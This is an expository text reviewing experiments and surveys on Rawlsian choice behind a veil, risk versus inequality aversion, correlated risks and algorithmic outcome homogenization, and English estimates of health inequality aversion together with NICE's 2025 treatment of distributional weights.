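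A 1993 study by Gregory Mitchell and others is the main exception. Its participants also acted as unpaid advisers to an imaginary society, and between 65% and 83% of them favoured Rawls's worst-off rule, depending on how far hard work and ability determined incomes there. Michelbach and colleagues doubt this finding because the study measured inequality by the absolute gap between income groups, which can make people who want equality for its own sake appear to favour the worst-off rule.

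Teng and colleagues argue that most experiments tested Rawls's theory unfairly because their payments were not primary goods. In their version, two players divided an amount in experimental currency, with outcomes ranging from 240 for one and 0 for the other to 80 each. Afterwards, both earned 30 for every slider they moved to exactly 50. Players who had received at least 75 could see a slider's position as a number, which made the task much easier, while the others had to judge it by eye. Only the equal split let both players see the numbers, and a clear majority chose it. When the experimenters made not seeing the numbers less of a disadvantage, more than a third still chose the equal split.

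This supports Rawls's claim that the worst-off rule makes sense when a bad position cuts people off from what they need later, but it doesn't show that the players cared about the worst-off. The most unequal division paid 120 on average, compared with 80 for the equal one, but gave a player only a 50% chance of seeing the numbers. A player who expected to finish at least three more sliders with the numbers than without them would earn more on average from the equal split, and so would have chosen as Rawls predicted even if they cared only about their own expected earnings.

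### Fear for oneself and dislike of inequality

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's transcripts contain signs of both inequality aversion and risk aversion. One student wanted everyone to have the basics, because otherwise people would go without food and housing. Another didn't know whether their own skills would earn anything in the experiment, and wanted a system that guaranteed everyone some money. When a third proposed the rule with the widest spread of payments, someone replied, "You're feeling lucky in other words." These students were all discussing the same choice, so we could not tell from their votes alone which motive they were expressing.

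Schildberg-Hörisch separated insurance from concern for equality by having the students make the same decision with nobody else involved. They again split €12 between two positions and were assigned one at random, but the money for the other position went to nobody. A transfer could then only be insurance. If students transferred more when there was another person, the extra amount would show a concern for equality.

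| | Alone | Behind the veil |
|---|---|---|
| Average transfer, everyone | €3.07 | €3.48 |
| Average transfer, women | €3.69 | €5.00 |
| Average transfer, men | €2.72 | €2.81 |
| Chose the equal split, everyone | 4.2% | 13.7% |
| Chose the equal split, women | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Chose the equal split, men | 3.7% | 8.8% |

Most of the apparent generosity was insurance against ending up in the poorer position. In a third version, students who knew that they held the richer position transferred only €1.61 on average. They transferred nearly twice as much when they didn't know their position and nobody else was affected, and only a little more than that when somebody else was. This further increase was not significant when Hörisch compared all the decisions in one version with all those in the other (p = 0.20), but it was when she compared each student's own two decisions (p = 0.04). Women accounted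 for the increase, but only 40 women made the choice behind the veil, so the size of the difference between the sexes is uncertain.

The average change was small because larger changes in both directions partly offset each other. Behind the veil, 35% of the students transferred more than they had alone, 21% transferred less and 44% the same amount. Fourteen students chose the equal split behind the veil but not when alone. This contradicts a long-standing objection to Rawls that only infinitely risk-averse people would choose the worst-off rule. People with an ordinary dislike of risk can choose it if they also care enough about equality.

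Johansson-Stenman, Daruvala and Carlsson (2001), in *Are people inequality averse or just risk averse?*, used two sets of hypothetical choices to separate inequality aversion from risk aversion. People chose between lotteries, which measured their risk aversion, and between imagined societies, which measured how much income they would give up to live in a more equal one. Their own income in each society was certain, so the second measure involved no personal risk. For example, someone who prefers $28,000 in a fairly equal society to $30,000 in a very unequal one is giving up $2,000 for equality and gaining no insurance.

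The median coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, was between 2 and 3. The value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/income^γ, so a higher γ means that this value falls faster as income rises. At 0 a person cares only about average income, and at 1 utility is logarithmic. Someone with an even chance of earning $20,000 or $40,000, an average of $30,000, would accept a guaranteed $26,700 instead if γ is 2, and $25,300 if it is 3. In the practice problem, both values of γ favour distribution 3, as logarithmic utility does.

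Economists often use the same coefficient, γ, to measure society's inequality aversion. With γ between 2 and 3, an extra dollar counts four to eight times as much when it goes to a household with half the income. A government that set taxes using those weights would be relying on people's caution about their own incomes, without knowing how much they mind inequality between others. Women and left-wing voters were more averse than other people to both risk and inequality, so a group's choices behind a veil could easily reflect both.

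The distinction also determines whether the answers support an additive objective. If people behind the veil care only about their own risk, their choices lead to Harsanyi's average, which is additive because each person's utility depends only on that person's income. Questions about personal lotteries would then be enough to find the utility function, without showing anyone a whole distribution. But if people dislike inequality itself, everyone's utility depends on everyone else's income, and the objective is no longer additive. Johansson-Stenman and colleagues allow for this in their model, where a rise in a very high income can reduce total welfare by making the society more unequal. Manski's *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) criticises economists for often assuming that everyone has the same self-centred preferences, when people may differ both in what they want for themselves and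 in what distribution they want. Researchers who measure aversion to unequal health also have to separate concern about one's own risk from dislike of inequality.

The effect of removing the chooser's own stake depends on what the chooser knows. Traub and colleagues had the same people choose both for themselves and as umpires with no share in the result. When the odds of each income were known, about half became more averse to inequality as umpires and a quarter became less so. When the odds were unknown, the proportions were reversed. A researcher therefore can't correct for choosers' fear for themselves by subtracting a fixed amount from their measured preference for equality.

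### From choice to justice

Frohlich and Oppenheimer wanted their results to count as evidence about justice itself. They assume that any principle people would accept unanimously under ideally impartial conditions is a valid principle of justice. Their laboratory approximates those conditions, so they conclude that a principle groups unanimously adopt there has a claim to be just, and that one with almost no support can presumably be rejected.

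The approximation is open to doubt because the students still knew their sex, talents and politics. Frohlich and Oppenheimer therefore checked whether background made a difference. Polish and North American students differed in their attitudes to risk, luck and individual achievement, but under the standard conditions nine of the 12 Polish groups and all 14 North American groups chose a floor. The difference was not statistically significant, though a comparison of 26 groups could have missed a fairly large one, and all the participants were university students.

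The premise about justice is harder to defend. Hare objected that people in Rawls's thought experiment know too little to determine their choice, so the philosopher fills the gap with his own intuitions. An experiment makes the conditions explicit, but the experimenter still has to choose the stakes and the odds. Teng and colleagues raised support for the worst-off rule from a minority to a majority by making the consequences of a low payment worse. If choices behind a veil settled what is just, the just distribution would depend on how hard the experimenters made a slider task. The same problem arises in any experiment that uses a veil, including those on which rule an AI assistant should follow.

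Motive also matters, because a student who makes the same transfer behind the veil as when alone may only be showing how much risk they will accept with €12. That is useful for designing insurance, but it is weak evidence of what the student thinks people owe each other. Harsanyi could reply that impartiality means treating everyone's risks as one's own, so prudence behind the veil is morality. Even so, the student has applied their own taste for risk to someone who may be far more cautious.

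In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls later compared the difference principle with an alternative that keeps equal liberties and fair opportunities but maximises average utility while guaranteeing a suitable social minimum. He still preferred the difference principle, but admitted that the case for it was less evident than the case for the liberties and opportunities. The alternative resembles the rule that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups adopted. But the students voted only on money, whereas the alternative also guarantees liberties and opportunities, which already protect people from much of what Rawls feared.

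The 78% also overstates how much the students agreed, because a rule with a floor requires a further choice about how high the floor should be. The average floor was about $10,300 a year in Manitoba, $11,300 in Florida and $19,700 in Warsaw. Floors also varied within each place, with a standard deviation of $3,900 in Maryland. In the practice problem, a floor of $12,000 selects distribution 1, which has the highest average income, and a floor of $15,000 selects distribution 4, which is best for the poorest. Two groups could therefore vote for the same principle while one wanted the policy that Harsanyi's rule favors and the other wanted the policy that Rawls's rule favors.

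## Choosing how risks fall across a population

In the income experiments, people chose between fixed distributions, and chance determined only who got which place. Policies can also differ in how they distribute risk across people. Rohde and Rohde (2015), in *Managing social risks*, give the example of two vaccines. One partly protects everybody, while the other protects some people completely and does nothing for the rest. If both prevent the same number of infections, an additive objective with a fixed penalty per infection rates them equally, but people may prefer one to the other.

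### One house in a hundred

Imagine a village of 100 households that loses one house a year on average. This could happen in four ways:

- fires break out separately, and each house has a 1% chance of burning down;
- a flood has a 1% chance of destroying all 100 houses;
- the authorities demolish one house to make way for a road, and draw lots to decide which;
- the authorities demolish one house and pick it without a draw.

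| | Fires | Flood | Demolition by lot | Demolition without a draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of houses lost | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of the number lost | 0.99 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that nobody loses a house | 36.6% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance that everybody does | practically 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Each household's own risk | 1% | 1% | 1% | 100% for one, 0% for the others |

If a lost house counts as 1 and a surviving house as 0, one household's result has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. When fires are independent, these variances add up, so the number of houses lost has a variance of 100 × 0.0099 = 0.99. In the flood, the number lost is always 100 times any one household's result, so its variance is 100² × 0.0099 = 99. Between these extremes, if every pair of households has the same correlation ρ, the variance is 0.99 × (1 + 99ρ). A correlation of only 0.1 raises the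 variance from 0.99 to about 10.8.

The four cases differ in three ways that the average does not show:

- Unequal chances beforehand, which economists call ex ante inequality. Only the demolition without a draw has them.
- Unequal results afterwards, or ex post inequality. The flood never produces them, because every household keeps its house or every household loses it.
- The correlation of results, which determines how much the total varies. Rohde and Rohde call this variation collective risk.

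People may prefer the flood to the fires because they dislike unequal results, or the fires to the flood because they dread a catastrophe. A fixed penalty per house reflects neither preference, since the average penalty is the same in all four cases. Squaring the number of houses lost before averaging gives 1.99 for the fires, 100 for the flood and 1 for each demolition. This penalises catastrophes, but the two demolitions still score the same because they differ only in each house's chance of being lost beforehand.

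### Five ways to pay ten people

Rohde and Rohde tested these preferences with 55 undergraduates in Rotterdam, in sessions of 11. Each student chose between ways of paying the other ten. At the end of a session, the experimenters picked one student and one of that student's choices at random, and paid the others accordingly. The chooser always received €7.50, and so had nothing to gain. There were five ways to pay:

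- separate draws, in which each person has their own 50% chance of €10 and otherwise gets €5;
- one draw for all, in which everybody gets €10 or everybody gets €5;
- a random half, in which five people drawn by lot get €10 and the others get €5;
- a half by student number, in which the €10 goes to the five people whose student numbers have the lowest sums of digits;
- €7.50 for everyone.

The students compared every pair. They then did the same for two other versions with the same average, one with a 20% chance of €11.50 and an 80% chance of €6.50, and one with a 30% chance of €4 and a 70% chance of €9. The table shows how often they chose the row option over the column option across all three versions.

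| | One draw for all | Random half | Half by student number | €7.50 for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | 58% | 73% | 77% | 47% |
| €7.50 for everyone | 56% | 64% | 65% | – |
| One draw for all | – | 61% | 64% | 44% |
| Random half | 39% | – | 68% | 36% |

The students preferred choosing which half would receive more at random, rather than by student number, in 68% of choices. Both options give five people more than the other five, so the students were objecting to people having unequal chances of being in the half that receives more.

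The evidence about correlation comes from the choice between separate draws and one draw for all, which give each person the same individual prospects. Students chose separate draws 58% of the time. Rohde and Rohde report this as significant (p = 0.043), but their test treats each student's three answers as independent. Of the 55 students, 22 chose separate draws all three times and 13 chose the single draw all three times. If they had answered at random, only about 14 would have given the same answer every time. Counting each student once, by the option they chose more often, gives 32 for separate draws and 23 for the single draw, a margin that chance could easily produce (p = 0.28). Most students therefore seem to have cared about correlation, but they disagreed about whether it was good or bad.

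The large margin for separate draws over the random half is harder to explain, because the two options produce nearly the same inequality. Rohde and Rohde fitted a weight to each kind of inequality and risk, and concluded that students disliked unequal chances and individual risk but liked unequal results and collective risk. They suggest that the students may have wanted to leave as much as possible to chance to avoid feeling responsible. However, four weights can reproduce any pattern of scores among five options, so the regression describes the choices more than it explains them. The students may simply have liked that, under separate draws, one person's win does not reduce anyone else's chance of winning.

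When Rohde and Rohde left the other three measures out of the regression, the apparent liking for unequal results turned into a dislike. A study of inequality aversion that varies inequality and correlation together, without separating their effects, could therefore get the direction of a preference wrong.

The students were also dividing small gains, and might have answered differently about losses. Rohde and Rohde say their results agree with two surveys about deaths, by Keller and Sarin in 1988 and by Bian and Keller in 1999. In a 2003 experiment by Kroll and Davidovitz, however, eight-year-olds preferred a common draw to separate ones. The children were in the group that the draw affected, so they may have been thinking about themselves.

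In *Risk Taking With Social Consequences*, Clist, D'Exelle and Verschoor (2024) also gave participants a stake. They asked 320 people in rural Uganda to choose a lottery for themselves and an anonymous partner. Sometimes both won or lost together, sometimes one won exactly when the other lost, and sometimes the results were unrelated. About two-fifths took more risk when the results were opposite than when they were the same, a third took less, and a quarter took the same amount. Clist and colleagues count the two-fifths as seeking inequality, perhaps because people in these villages expect winners to share. But only a slim majority of participants fell into the same category with two different partners, so some of these differences are probably noise.

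### Diamond's coin

The preference for a random half is a version of an objection the economist Peter Diamond raised against Harsanyi in 1967. Harsanyi's theorem, which makes a group's utility a weighted sum of its members' utilities, assumes society ranks gambles by expected utility. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) presents Diamond's counterexample as follows.

1. A government has one indivisible good to give to A or B, who are identical.
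2. Society is indifferent between A getting it and B getting it, so both results have the same value, v.
3. A fair coin toss has an expected value of ½v + ½v = v.
4. The coin toss is therefore no better than giving the good to A outright.

Many people think that tossing a coin for the good is better than giving it to A, because the toss gives B a fair chance. A welfare function can also rank the toss higher if it is applied to people's chances instead of their results. If having the good is worth 1 and not having it is worth 0, the product of the two people's expected utilities is 1 × 0 = 0 when A is given the good and ½ × ½ = ¼ with a toss. Multiplying the two people's utilities in each outcome and then averaging gives 0 in both cases, because one person always goes without.

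A common reply, which Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, trace to the philosopher John Broome, is that step 2 leaves out the unfair treatment that someone suffers, on top of the loss, when they lose without having had a chance. If that treatment lowers B's utility by 0.1, giving the good to A outright is worth 0.9 in total and the toss is worth 1, so an ordinary sum of utilities favours the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but point out that it doesn't tell us how to redescribe the results, or whether we can do so without contradiction. It also doesn't tell us how much weight to give unfairness. A survey could ask about that case by case, but only if each case included how the decision was made.

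### Whether to toss again

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that nature already randomises through people's genes and life histories, and asked why an official lottery should be any fairer. Epstein and Segal answered that society should draw lots only between options it ranks equally, and that an earlier draw, including one by nature, can break the tie.

Another difficulty is that if a coin toss is better than giving the good to A, it seems that the government should toss again after A wins, and keep tossing forever. Epstein and Segal reply that B has already had a fair chance after the first toss, so A's and B's claims are no longer equal.

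They use an example to show what happens if society forgets the earlier draw. Two people have equal claims to one unit of health, which is worth 10 in utility to whoever gets it. They also have two units of money to share. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and two units are worth 3. Society wants to maximise the product of the two people's utilities.

- Before the toss, the best plan is to toss for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each has an expected utility of 7, and 7 × 7 = 49. Promising all the money to the loser would score only 6.5 × 6.5 = 42.25.
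- After the toss, keeping to the plan gives 12 × 2 = 24, and handing all the money to the loser gives 10 × 3 = 30.

A society that recalculates after the toss will therefore break its own plan unless it still counts the chance the loser had.

*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people change their minds in this way. Earlier experiments had found support for equalising chances and for equalising results. The paper cites one by Alexander Cappelen and others (2013), in which people were particularly unwilling to accept differences that came from luck instead of choice. Clist and colleagues include that experiment among several in which a mix of the two views explains participants' decisions.

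In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, students in San Diego divided lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families. There were 20 tickets, and the family with the winning one received $10. A computer had already allocated ten, often very unequally, and the student allocated the other ten. If the computer gave all its tickets to family A, most students would give all of theirs to family B, so that each family had a 50% chance.

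The experimenters then drew the winning ticket. If it was one of the student's ten, they told the student this, without revealing which ticket it was, and let the student reallocate the ten. Family A's tickets from the computer could no longer win, and many students split their own tickets five and five. In 44.3% of the cases where students could revise, they first equalised the families' overall chances and then switched to the five-five split. They equalised the overall chances and kept that allocation in only 17.2% of these cases.

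The switch undoes the original aim. Family A wins half the time with the computer's tickets and half of the remaining cases after the reallocation, so its overall chance is 50% + 25% = 75%.

Andreoni and colleagues looked for signs that the students regretted this by letting 72 students give up the chance to revise. The students wanted to commit in 40.6% of cases, wanted to stay flexible in 30.2%, and had no preference in the rest. But those who had consistently switched in earlier rounds chose flexibility more than half the time and commitment only 17% of the time. The demand for commitment came mostly from students who rarely revised anyway, perhaps because they wanted to avoid entering their answers twice.

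In another version, 46 students had to say before the draw what they would want if one of their tickets won. They asked for an equal split of their own tickets in 57% of cases, and kept the allocation that equalised the overall chances in only 16%. Students explained their revisions with answers such as "Same as before". Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most were applying a simple rule of treating the families equally at the moment of choosing, and saw no conflict between their two choices.

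It is unclear whether the students noticed that the rule gave family A a 75% chance. Some may have known and thought it irrelevant, while others may not have worked it out. This matters for outcome-level elicitation because a question about a whole policy can state the overall chances. If students still chose the equal split after reading "75% for A and 25% for B", their objective would have to include how the decision is made as well as its results. If they changed their minds, the separate questions about each stage would have misrepresented what they wanted.

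### When every system refuses the same person

Several decisions about one person can also be correlated. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten firms, and each firm wrongly refuses 10% of them. If the firms' mistakes are independent, about 650 people receive at least one wrong refusal, but almost certainly nobody receives ten. If all the firms use the same screening model, the same 100 people are refused by all ten firms, and the other 900 receive no wrong refusals. Both cases produce 1,000 wrong refusals, and a firm cannot tell which case it is in by looking at its own error rate.

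Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this pattern outcome homogenization. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent:

homogenization = share failed by every system / (failure rate of system 1 × failure rate of system 2 × …)

If two firms each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, we would expect both to wrongly refuse 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of applicants. The measure is the actual share divided by this expected share, so if both firms wrongly refuse 4% of applicants, it is 4. If the firms share a model, they wrongly refuse the same 10% of applicants, and the measure is 10% / 1% = 10.

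Bommasani and colleagues divide by the expected share so that a system's high overall accuracy cannot hide the people it always fails. But the measure can then rise even as fewer people suffer. If the shared model's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the measure rises from 10 to 100, while the number of people whom both firms refuse falls from 100 in 1,000 to 10. The share before the division is more useful to someone who mainly cares how many people are shut out.

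In one set of experiments, Bommasani and colleagues trained models for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone had a job or health insurance, on data about the same people. They trained some models on identical examples and others on separate random samples. The models trained on identical examples generally failed the same people more often, although error rates hardly changed. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compared groups could have missed it. The experiments counted any wrong prediction as a failure, including one that might have benefited the person.

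Sharing a large pretrained model had less consistent effects. On photographs of faces, models trained from scratch were more homogeneous than those built on a shared model, contrary to what Bommasani and colleagues expected. On text, the result depended on how they adapted the shared model to each task.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that sharing an algorithm can also hurt the firms that use it. In their model, two firms each hire one person from a ranked list of candidates. Each firm can get its list from its own human evaluators or from an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. Under two conditions on the errors in the rankings, each firm can do best by adopting the algorithm, yet both end up with worse employees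 on average than if both had used human evaluators.

1. If the algorithm were only as accurate as the human evaluators, the firm that chose second would do better with its own independent ranking than with the next name on the shared list.
2. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where a firm whose competitor uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or with people.
3. At that point, two firms with the algorithm do only as well as a firm with human evaluators facing a competitor with the algorithm. That firm would do better if its competitor used people too, because a less accurate competitor is more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

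If the algorithm is slightly better, each firm strictly prefers to adopt it, but the loss remains. Kleinberg and Raghavan find this loss even though they measure welfare simply by adding up the quality of the people hired. They treat the harm to applicants whom every firm rejects as a separate concern.

Neither paper surveyed the public about correlated failure. Bommasani and colleagues argue that it is harmful, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that people in a just society must relate to each other as equals. They also accept that some people may deserve rejection everywhere, such as would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam. Keller and Sarin and Bian and Keller did survey people about correlated deaths, but preferences about many people suffering one harm together may not carry over to one person suffering many harms. Researchers could ask people whether it is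 worse for ten firms to refuse the same 100 applicants or for those 1,000 refusals to be spread over about 650 applicants. They could then ask how many extra wrong refusals respondents would accept to avoid the pattern they consider worse.

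## How averse the English public is to unequal health, and what NICE did with the answer

For more than twenty years, health economists have asked people how much total health they would give up to have it spread more evenly. In England, the richest fifth of people can expect about 74 years of life in full health, and the poorest fifth about 62. The programme that adds the most healthy years overall may widen this gap, for example because richer people are more likely to respond to a reminder letter. A health service that wants to follow the public's preferences therefore needs to know how strongly people object to the gap.

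### Seven choices between two programmes

Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, surveyed 244 members of the public online. Respondents learned about the health gap between the richest and poorest fifths, then made seven choices between two programmes the government might fund. Programme A always gave the richest fifth 7 more healthy years and the poorest fifth 3. Programme B gave the richest fifth 3 more years, while its gain for the poorest fifth fell from 8 years in the first choice to 2 in the last. Respondents could also call the programmes equally good. Because they were judging a public policy, caution about their own prospects should have affected their answers less than it does behind a veil of ignorance.

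The point at which a respondent switches from B to A shows how much total health they would give up for equality. When B gives the poor 7 years, both programmes add 10 years across the two groups, so someone who cares only about the total is indifferent between them. Someone who still prefers B when it gives the poor 5 years is accepting a total of 8 years instead of 10.

| B's gain for the poorest fifth at the point of indifference | What the respondent values | Share |
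|---|---|---|
| More than 7 years | Gains for the rich above gains for the poor | 15.6% |
| 7 years | Total health only | 2.9% |
| Between 3 and 7 years | Both groups' health, with extra weight on the poor | 51.0% |
| 3 years | The health of the poor only | 3.6% |
| Less than 3 years | A smaller gap, even if nobody gains from it | 27.0% |

About 82% of respondents would give up some total health to narrow the gap. The 27% in the last row went further, preferring B even when the poor gained 3 years under either programme and the rich gained 4 fewer years under B. Economists call this levelling down. These percentages exclude people whose answers switched back and forth.

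### One number for a whole distribution

To turn a switching point into an objective, researchers need a social welfare function. The usual choice is the Atkinson function, which the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1970. It converts a distribution into its equally distributed equivalent (EDE), the level of health that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everybody had it:

EDE = (mean of h^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε))

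Here *h* is a person's or group's healthy years and ε is the inequality aversion parameter. At ε = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean replaces it. At ε = 0 the EDE is the ordinary average, and as ε grows it approaches the health of the worst-off.

Suppose there are two equally large groups. Policy A gives one group 62 healthy years and the other 76, while policy B gives them 66 and 71. A has the higher average, 69 against 68.5.

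- At ε = 1, A scores √(62 × 76) = 68.64 and B scores √(66 × 71) = 68.45, so A wins.
- At ε = 5, we raise each figure to the power −4, take the average, and raise that to the power −1/4. A scores 67.27 and B scores 68.27, so B wins.

| ε | EDE of policy A (62 and 76) | EDE of policy B (66 and 71) | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.00 | 68.50 | A |
| 1 | 68.64 | 68.45 | A |
| 1.4 | 68.50 | 68.44 | A |
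| 3.2 | 67.87 | 68.35 | B |
| 5 | 67.27 | 68.27 | B |
| 10.95 | 65.65 | 68.01 | B |

Policies A and B tie when ε is about 1.6, so someone who is indifferent between them has roughly that ε. Survey researchers infer ε from a respondent's switching point in the same way.

The parameter ε weights gains in health the same way the coefficient γ weights gains in income. A small health gain for the poorest fifth therefore counts (74/62)^ε times as much as the same gain for the richest fifth.

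Robson and colleagues found a median ε of 10.95, which gives a weight of about 7. The Kolm function, which responds to absolute gaps in health instead of ratios, gave a weight of 6.2. They used the median because a respondent who cares only about the poor has an infinite ε, which would make the mean infinite too.

The estimate of 10.95 is less precise than it looks. It corresponds to someone who prefers B when B gives the poor 4 years, but prefers A when B gives them only 3. The researchers assume this person is indifferent at 3.5 years, where B leaves the groups with 65.5 and 77 healthy years and A leaves them with 65 and 81. Anyone with a finite ε above about 7.4 would have given the same seven answers. The reported 95% confidence interval runs from 10.95 to 10.95 only because the median stayed in the same category when the researchers resampled their data.

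One example of how a health service could apply an estimate of ε compares two bowel cancer screening reminders, either of which a fixed budget could pay for. A reminder sent to everyone would add 4,000 healthy years per 100,000 people, while one aimed at deprived areas would add 3,850. The targeted reminder is better if ε is above 8. At 10.95, its benefit in EDE terms is 3,310, compared with 3,260 for the universal reminder. But a respondent with an ε of 7.5 would have given the same survey answers and favoured the universal reminder.

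The Atkinson function also cannot represent levelling down, which more than a quarter of the sample chose, because it counts extra health as an improvement at every value of ε. When *h* is each person's health, the function is additive across people, like the prioritarian functions that Adler describes. But the surveys apply it to group averages, so ten extra years for one poor person count the same as one extra year for each of ten poor people.

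### How the question changes the answer

The share of people who choose levelling down depends heavily on how researchers present the choice. Cookson, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *E‐learning and health inequality aversion*, gave the seven choices to members of the public in York and analysed the answers of 59. Among the 29 who answered on paper, 75.9% gave answers the researchers call strict egalitarian, meaning that they cared only about the poor or would level down. When this group answered again after watching an animated debate between characters defending different views, the share fell to 20.7%.

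The other 30 people used an interactive version with a slider, which showed how each choice affected total health and the gap. Even before the video, only 23.3% of them gave strict egalitarian answers. However, 26.7% favoured the rich, which nobody in the paper group did. The slider started at the end of the scale that favoured the rich, which may have influenced them.

Cookson and colleagues think many people who read the paper version focused on the gap and overlooked the lost health. They also acknowledge that the video may have been biased, since it called the strict egalitarian a "Socialist" and gave the last and longest speech to a character it called "pragmatic". The 2016 survey used a video animation from the same line of research, so its 27% is probably lower than a plain questionnaire would have produced. People who had seen the trade-off spelled out still gave the poor much more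 weight, with a median ε of 10.9 in the paper group after the video and 5.4 in the slider group.

The labels on the groups may matter too. In *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, McNamara, Holmes and colleagues (2019) reviewed 15 UK studies with 26 to 3,669 participants each. Aversion was generally stronger in the seven studies that described the groups by wealth or social class than in the eight that used neutral labels. In one study with neutral labels, respondents valued five more years for someone who would otherwise die at 60 only 1.37 times as much as for someone who would otherwise die at 80. In interviews by Paul Dolan and Aki Tsuchiya, people valued a gain for an unskilled worker with a life expectancy of 73 at least 6.8 times as much as one for a professional with a life expectancy of 78.

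However, studies with different labels also tended to ask different kinds of question. All four studies that used a trade-off like the one between programmes A and B had social labels, so the review can't separate the effect of the label from that of the format. A simpler question about rich and poor gave the opposite result. When Paul Anand and Allan Wailoo asked who should have priority for treatment, only 8% chose a poor person with a life expectancy of 70 over a rich person who could expect to live about 15 years longer. The rest wanted to treat them equally.

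In *Aversion to Health Inequality* (Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti, 2023), 337 UK participants repeatedly divided a budget among three hypothetical people, some of whom gained more health than others from the same resources. The three people were anonymous for the first ten rounds. The task stayed the same for the next ten, but participants also saw each person's income. Giving the whole budget to the person who gained most would have maximised total health, but nobody consistently did this.

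The researchers estimated ε at 1.4 when they treated all the choices as those of one typical person. When they estimated it separately for each participant, the median was 3.2, and 31.5% of participants were at 15 or above, which is close to caring only about the worst-off. The policies in the worked example tie at ε = 1.6, so A is preferable under the first estimate and B under the second. The researchers found a similar reversal in a simulated population, where the typical person preferred the policy with more total health but 51.3% of participants preferred the more equal one.

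Income labels had a modest effect. About 23% of participants gave significantly more health to the poorest person, 5% gave more to the richest, and the rest did not clearly favour either. For a poor person with 62 healthy years and a rich one with 74, the median weight on the poor person's gain was 1.75 without income labels and 2.4 with them. In six more rounds, the researchers told participants how much income differences caused the differences in health gains, but this had no effect on average.

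| Study | Groups | ε | Weight on a gain at 62 healthy years relative to 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolan and Tsuchiya, 130 people in York | Social classes | 28.9 | 166 |
| Online survey by Robson and colleagues, 244 people in England | Richest and poorest fifths | 10.95 | 7 |
| Cookson and colleagues, 29 people on paper after the video | Richest and poorest fifths | 10.9 | 7 |
| Cookson and colleagues, 30 people with the slider | Richest and poorest fifths | 5.4 | 2.6 |
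| Budget experiment by Robson and colleagues, median of 337 people | Anonymous individuals | 3.2 | 1.75 |
| The same experiment, one typical person | Anonymous individuals | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The weight of 166 also shows the danger of applying a parameter outside the conditions in which researchers measured it. Dolan and Tsuchiya asked about life expectancies of 73 and 78, for which an ε of 28.9 gives a weight of about 7, but the same ε gives 166 when the gap is 12 years. An ε of 28.9 is also far higher than the median estimates for income, which Cookson and colleagues note typically lie between 0.5 and 3.

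Similar questionnaires can still produce similar results elsewhere. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* reports a median of 9.1 among 440 people, and a weight of about 7. But this agreement does not show what respondents had in mind. Field, Smith and Wickramasekera (2026), in *Why object to inequalities in health and wellbeing?*, warn that questions about socioeconomic groups may mix up dislike of unequal health with dislike of unequal finances or wellbeing. If so, a health service that used the resulting weight would be compensating people for low incomes through their medical care, whether or not respondents wanted that.

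### Who gains and who loses when a treatment is funded

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends new treatments, which the NHS in England must then fund. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each worth one year of full health, and normally counts them equally. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis adds an estimate of who gains and who loses health when the NHS funds a treatment. NICE's *Support document* (2025) explains how to do this analysis.

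1. Analysts divide the population into fifths by how deprived their neighbourhoods are.
2. They estimate the treatment's benefit in each fifth, which depends on how many people have the disease, how many take the treatment and how well it works for them.
3. They estimate how much health each fifth loses because the money is no longer available for other care.
4. They subtract the losses from the gains.

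Suppose a treatment adds 3,500 QALYs and costs an extra £60 million. If the NHS could buy a QALY elsewhere for £20,000, the same money would buy 3,000 QALYs, so the treatment's net benefit is 500 QALYs. The distribution of this benefit depends on who would have received the other care.

| QALYs | Most deprived fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Least deprived fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
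| Gain from the treatment | 900 | 800 | 700 | 600 | 500 | 3,500 |
| Net gain if the losses fall equally | 300 | 200 | 100 | 0 | −100 | 500 |
| Net gain if 24% of the losses fall on the most deprived fifth and 16% on the least | 180 | 140 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 500 |

The treatment favours deprived areas under both assumptions, but the difference between the top and bottom fifths is 400 QALYs under the first and 160 under the second. NICE makes equal losses the standard assumption and also requires the second scenario. Some studies suggest that losses fall more heavily on deprived groups, but those studies rest on strong assumptions.

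In a fifth step, an analyst could combine the results into one score using the Atkinson function and a value of ε from the surveys. In May 2025, NICE allowed companies to submit the first four steps as optional evidence but ruled out the fifth. The Centre for Health Economics at the University of York, which had developed the methods, welcomed the change in *CHE's health inequality methods used in NICE technology evaluation* (2025) and expected it to make a modest but real difference to funding decisions.

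### Why NICE refused the weights

NICE's *Health inequalities modular update* (2025), the report of its working group, accepts that the public would give up some total health for a smaller gap in health. It objects to putting a number on this preference. The estimates vary widely and come from very different methods, so it is unclear what the surveys are measuring. Nobody has established why such numbers should guide NICE's recommendations. NICE also expected new studies to produce different estimates, and it might struggle to change a set of weights once they were built into its analyses.

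Committees use their judgment instead. In 2025, NICE usually recommended treatments that cost less than £20,000 per QALY, and became harder to persuade as the cost rose above £30,000. A committee may now accept a higher cost if a treatment would substantially reduce health inequality, or insist on a lower one if it would substantially increase it. NICE expects this to happen only in exceptional cases.

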